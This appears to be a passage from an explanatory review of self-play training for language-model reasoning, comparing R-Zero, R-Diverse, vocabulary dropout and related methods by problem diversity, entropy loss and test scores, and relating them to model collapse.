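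In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found two ways R-Zero's proposer can satisfy this penalty and still repeat itself. First, the penalty compares problems only within one batch, so the proposer can return to problems from earlier iterations (the "local diversity illusion"). Second, the penalty compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both need the same pair of equations (the "surface diversity illusion").

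The language model GPT-4o judged whether R-Zero's new problems were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run. The share would rise somewhat even if the proposer never changed, because each iteration adds to the earlier problems that a new one could match. If a proposer picked 2,000 problems per iteration at random from 10,000 possibilities, about 18% of its problems would be repeats in the second iteration and 55% in the fifth. The initial 71% is therefore clearer evidence of repetition than the later rise.

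An April 2026 study tracked the narrowing more closely. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a version of R-Zero for five iterations on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured variety in several ways, including:

- Self-BLEU, which measures how much the problems overlap in wording.
- The novelty rate, which is the share of problems whose meaning differs enough from that of every problem in earlier iterations.
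- The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of problem a set contains. Four problems that form two identical pairs score 2.
- Epiplexity, which estimates how much a model could learn from the problems.

Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. The proposer's entropy, the Vendi score and epiplexity all settled early, while Self-BLEU and the novelty rate, which measure wording, hardly changed. A developer who tracked only those two would have missed the narrowing.

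The problems also became easier for the solver. The average share of answers that agreed rose from 50% to 86% for the smaller model and from 71% to 92% for the larger one, above the 70% limit for training problems. By the fifth iteration, only 6.4% of the larger model's problems fell within the permitted range. In these runs, the loop did not produce the steadily harder problems its reward was meant to encourage.

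### A memory of old problems

R-Diverse gives the proposer's training program a memory of all earlier problems that passed the difficulty filter. A new problem loses reward if it closely resembles any single one of them, or if it resembles the whole collection on average. The penalty is

½ × (closest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25),

where a negative bracket counts as 0. With a closest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.45, the penalty is 0.3. The highest possible reward for difficulty is 0.5 in this version, so more than half of it is gone.

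To compare problems by the method they require, a separate coding model translates each one into a Python program with neutral variable names. This removes story details such as chickens, rabbits and cars but keeps the equations. Another model turns each program into a vector, and the similarity of two problems is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Li and colleagues also use old problems for 30% of the solver's training, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

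With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five iterations and reached an average mathematics score of 52.6. Under R-Zero, its score fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to where it started. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5 with R-Diverse and ended at 53.1 with R-Zero. The share of R-Diverse's problems that GPT-4o classed as repeats fell from 59% to 53%, even though the stock of earlier problems kept growing.

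R-Diverse still treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so its success suggests that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline. Removing the memory, and with it the old problems in the solver's training, lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison by method lowered it by 2.1. Removing only the old problems lowered it by 1.4 points, so part of the benefit probably came from preventing forgetting rather than from more varied new problems.

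### Vocabulary dropout

Dineen and colleagues instead prevent the proposer from relying on fixed phrases. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. For each batch, their method, vocabulary dropout, selects a new random 15% or 25% of all tokens and sets their probability to zero, except for tokens that the required format needs.

If a template requires ten particular tokens and each has a 25% chance of being banned, all ten are available in about 6% of batches. In the other batches, the proposer must write something else, which may be a new problem or only new wording. Self-BLEU roughly halved and the Vendi score was about 15 higher than without dropout, which suggests that the proposer produced both.

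Some of this variety could have come from nonsense problems, so a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the problems from the last iteration. Among those with correct answers, the Vendi score was 7.1 higher with dropout for the smaller model and 2.8 higher for the larger one. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model because both versions had about 270 correct problems. For the larger model, the version with dropout had twice as many as the version without, and a bigger set can contain more kinds of problem just because of its size.

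The effect on the solver depended on the model and on how many tokens the program banned.

| Average test score | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| No dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% banned | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% banned | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The smaller model gained little from a mild ban and scored lower with a stronger one. The larger model gained an average of 4.4 points across six tests, but about 70% of that gain came from two competition tests, AMC and AIME 2025. The AMC score without dropout has a standard error of 7.7 points over three runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

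Dineen and colleagues also trained a new model on each final set of problems, after another language model had confirmed the answers. The model trained on the problems from dropout scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on problems from the ordinary loop. This suggests that dropout produced better training problems, although the sets may have differed in size as well as variety.

With or without dropout, the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell from between 56% and 81% in the first iteration to about 32% to 39% in the last. Dropout lowered scores by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

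### How much of the narrowing comes from the loop

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (October 2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi examined Absolute Zero using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell during training in both models but stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role. It fell more slowly in a version of the smaller model with a "frozen" proposer, which was not trained to write problems.

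Chae and colleagues suggest that the fall was slower because the frozen version updates the model for only one role, while ordinary self-play updates it for both. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the interaction between the two roles speeds up narrowing. Freezing may also have left the feedback loop in place, because if the same model still wrote the problems, its training as a solver could have changed them. Rewarding the proposer most for a 50% success rate, as R-Zero does, made little difference to entropy and lowered accuracy by 2%.

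Lower entropy can improve a model's first answer while making it less likely to solve unusual problems even when it gets many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.5%. Average success on the first attempt rises from 27.5% to about 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99% to 39%. Chae and colleagues found a similar pattern in self-play. The trained models did better than the original models with few attempts and worse with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

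Entropy also falls when a model trains on problems it did not write. Dineen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a fixed collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. Its average entropy per token fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 steps. With mild vocabulary dropout, entropy at the end of training was 3.8 times as high as without it.

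This training still contains a feedback loop, because the model learns from its own answers. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (July 2026) removed that loop too by using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four variants of noughts and crosses, using moves chosen by a game-solving program and none of the model's own.

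Better play naturally reduces variety, since a good player avoids bad moves. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the highest entropy that a player of a given accuracy could have. If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the player picks an optimal one with probability p, the maximum is

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. With five legal moves, two of them optimal, a player with 80% accuracy can have an entropy of up to 1.84 bits. A perfect player can still have 1 bit by choosing equally between the two optimal moves.

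The fine-tuned models fell well below this maximum, often early in training, before they were accurate. Training them on every optimal move in a position, instead of just one, preserved more variety. The single examples were therefore part of the cause, which shows that a fixed dataset can narrow behaviour without a feedback loop. These are small board games, so the results can't be used to estimate how much entropy a model would lose in mathematics or programming.

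The loss of entropy in self-play is therefore weak evidence about the proposer's contribution. A better test would be to train two copies of the same solver with equally difficult problems, the same way of checking answers and the same number of updates. One copy would get problems from a proposer that keeps learning from that copy's results, and the other would get problems that the proposer wrote before any training. Researchers would compare the copies' entropy on a set of problems that neither had seen.

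Huang and colleagues ran part of this comparison. Their 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 45.0 in mathematics after training on problems from an untrained proposer, and 49.9 after the full loop, which also trains the proposer. Training the proposer thus improved the solver's accuracy, but the researchers did not report whether it also made the solver's answers less varied.

The repetition among problems needs a separate test, because a proposer trained against a solver that never changes would probably also settle on a few kinds of problem that earn high reward. Running R-Zero with such a solver, and measuring the variety of the problems after each iteration, would show how much the solver's learning adds to the repetition.

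### Model collapse

"Model collapse" usually refers to the decline of models that repeatedly train on generated text. Hardt cites Shumailov and co-authors (2024) among the studies showing that such models can lose parts of the original data's range.

Rare subjects can disappear by chance when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose one of 100 training texts mentions a rare bird, and each model reproduces the proportions in its data perfectly. If the next model trains only on 100 new texts from the first, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the bird, in which case the next model can't bring it back. After ten such rounds, the chance that the bird has disappeared is about 84%, even though no reward favours other subjects.

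If the developers keep the original texts and add the new ones, the bird cannot disappear from the data. Even if nine rounds of generated text never mention it, one text in 1,000 still mentions it. Gerstgrasser and co-authors (2024) answered the warnings about collapse by arguing that accumulating data this way prevents it, and Hardt cites their work as evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop.

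Fresh data has a similar effect. If 20% of the training data in each round is new real text and the model reproduces its data exactly, any initial distortion shrinks by a fifth per round, to about 11% of its original size after ten rounds. Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on bias for photo labels that relies on the same correction from outside data. Hardt extends his work on stable signals to mixtures of real and generated text, and finds that keeping old generated text changes how quickly the model settles.

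Self-play differs from training a model to copy its earlier outputs because rewards favour some answers and problems over others. This can narrow behaviour much faster than random loss. But a reliable check can bring in outside information. In Absolute Zero, Python supplies correct answers in every round, although it does not determine which problems the model writes. R-Zero gets neither its answers nor its problems from outside. R-Diverse reuses old problems, but the model wrote those too, so they cannot serve as the real data in Gerstgrasser and co-authors' argument.

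Several newer systems give the loop more outside information. Dineen and colleagues describe R-Few, which adds a little human supervision, and SPICE, which bases its problems on retrieved documents. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) rewards the proposer for problems that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than with Absolute Zero's reward, by 1.5 points in coding, where the reference problems came from outside, and by 2.7 points in mathematics.

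*CompassPlay* also ran self-play in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It matched the total coverage that the older reward achieved in 150 iterations, with 40% less computing time. Total coverage counts every problem solved so far and cannot fall, so the result shows greater efficiency but does not rule out a slowdown. Pu and colleagues report that even their stable runs with a strict filter eventually stopped improving, because the proposer could write only a limited number of new problems.

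The models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Under R-Zero, the larger models declined later, but the results don't show whether a much larger model would avoid the decline or only postpone it.

Self-play is harder to extend to subjects where answers can't be checked reliably. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and the solver, but a judge that learns within the loop could come to share the solver's mistakes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that, without outside correction, proposers tend to write tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Difficulty is also hard to define when tasks have no correct answer from which to calculate a success rate.
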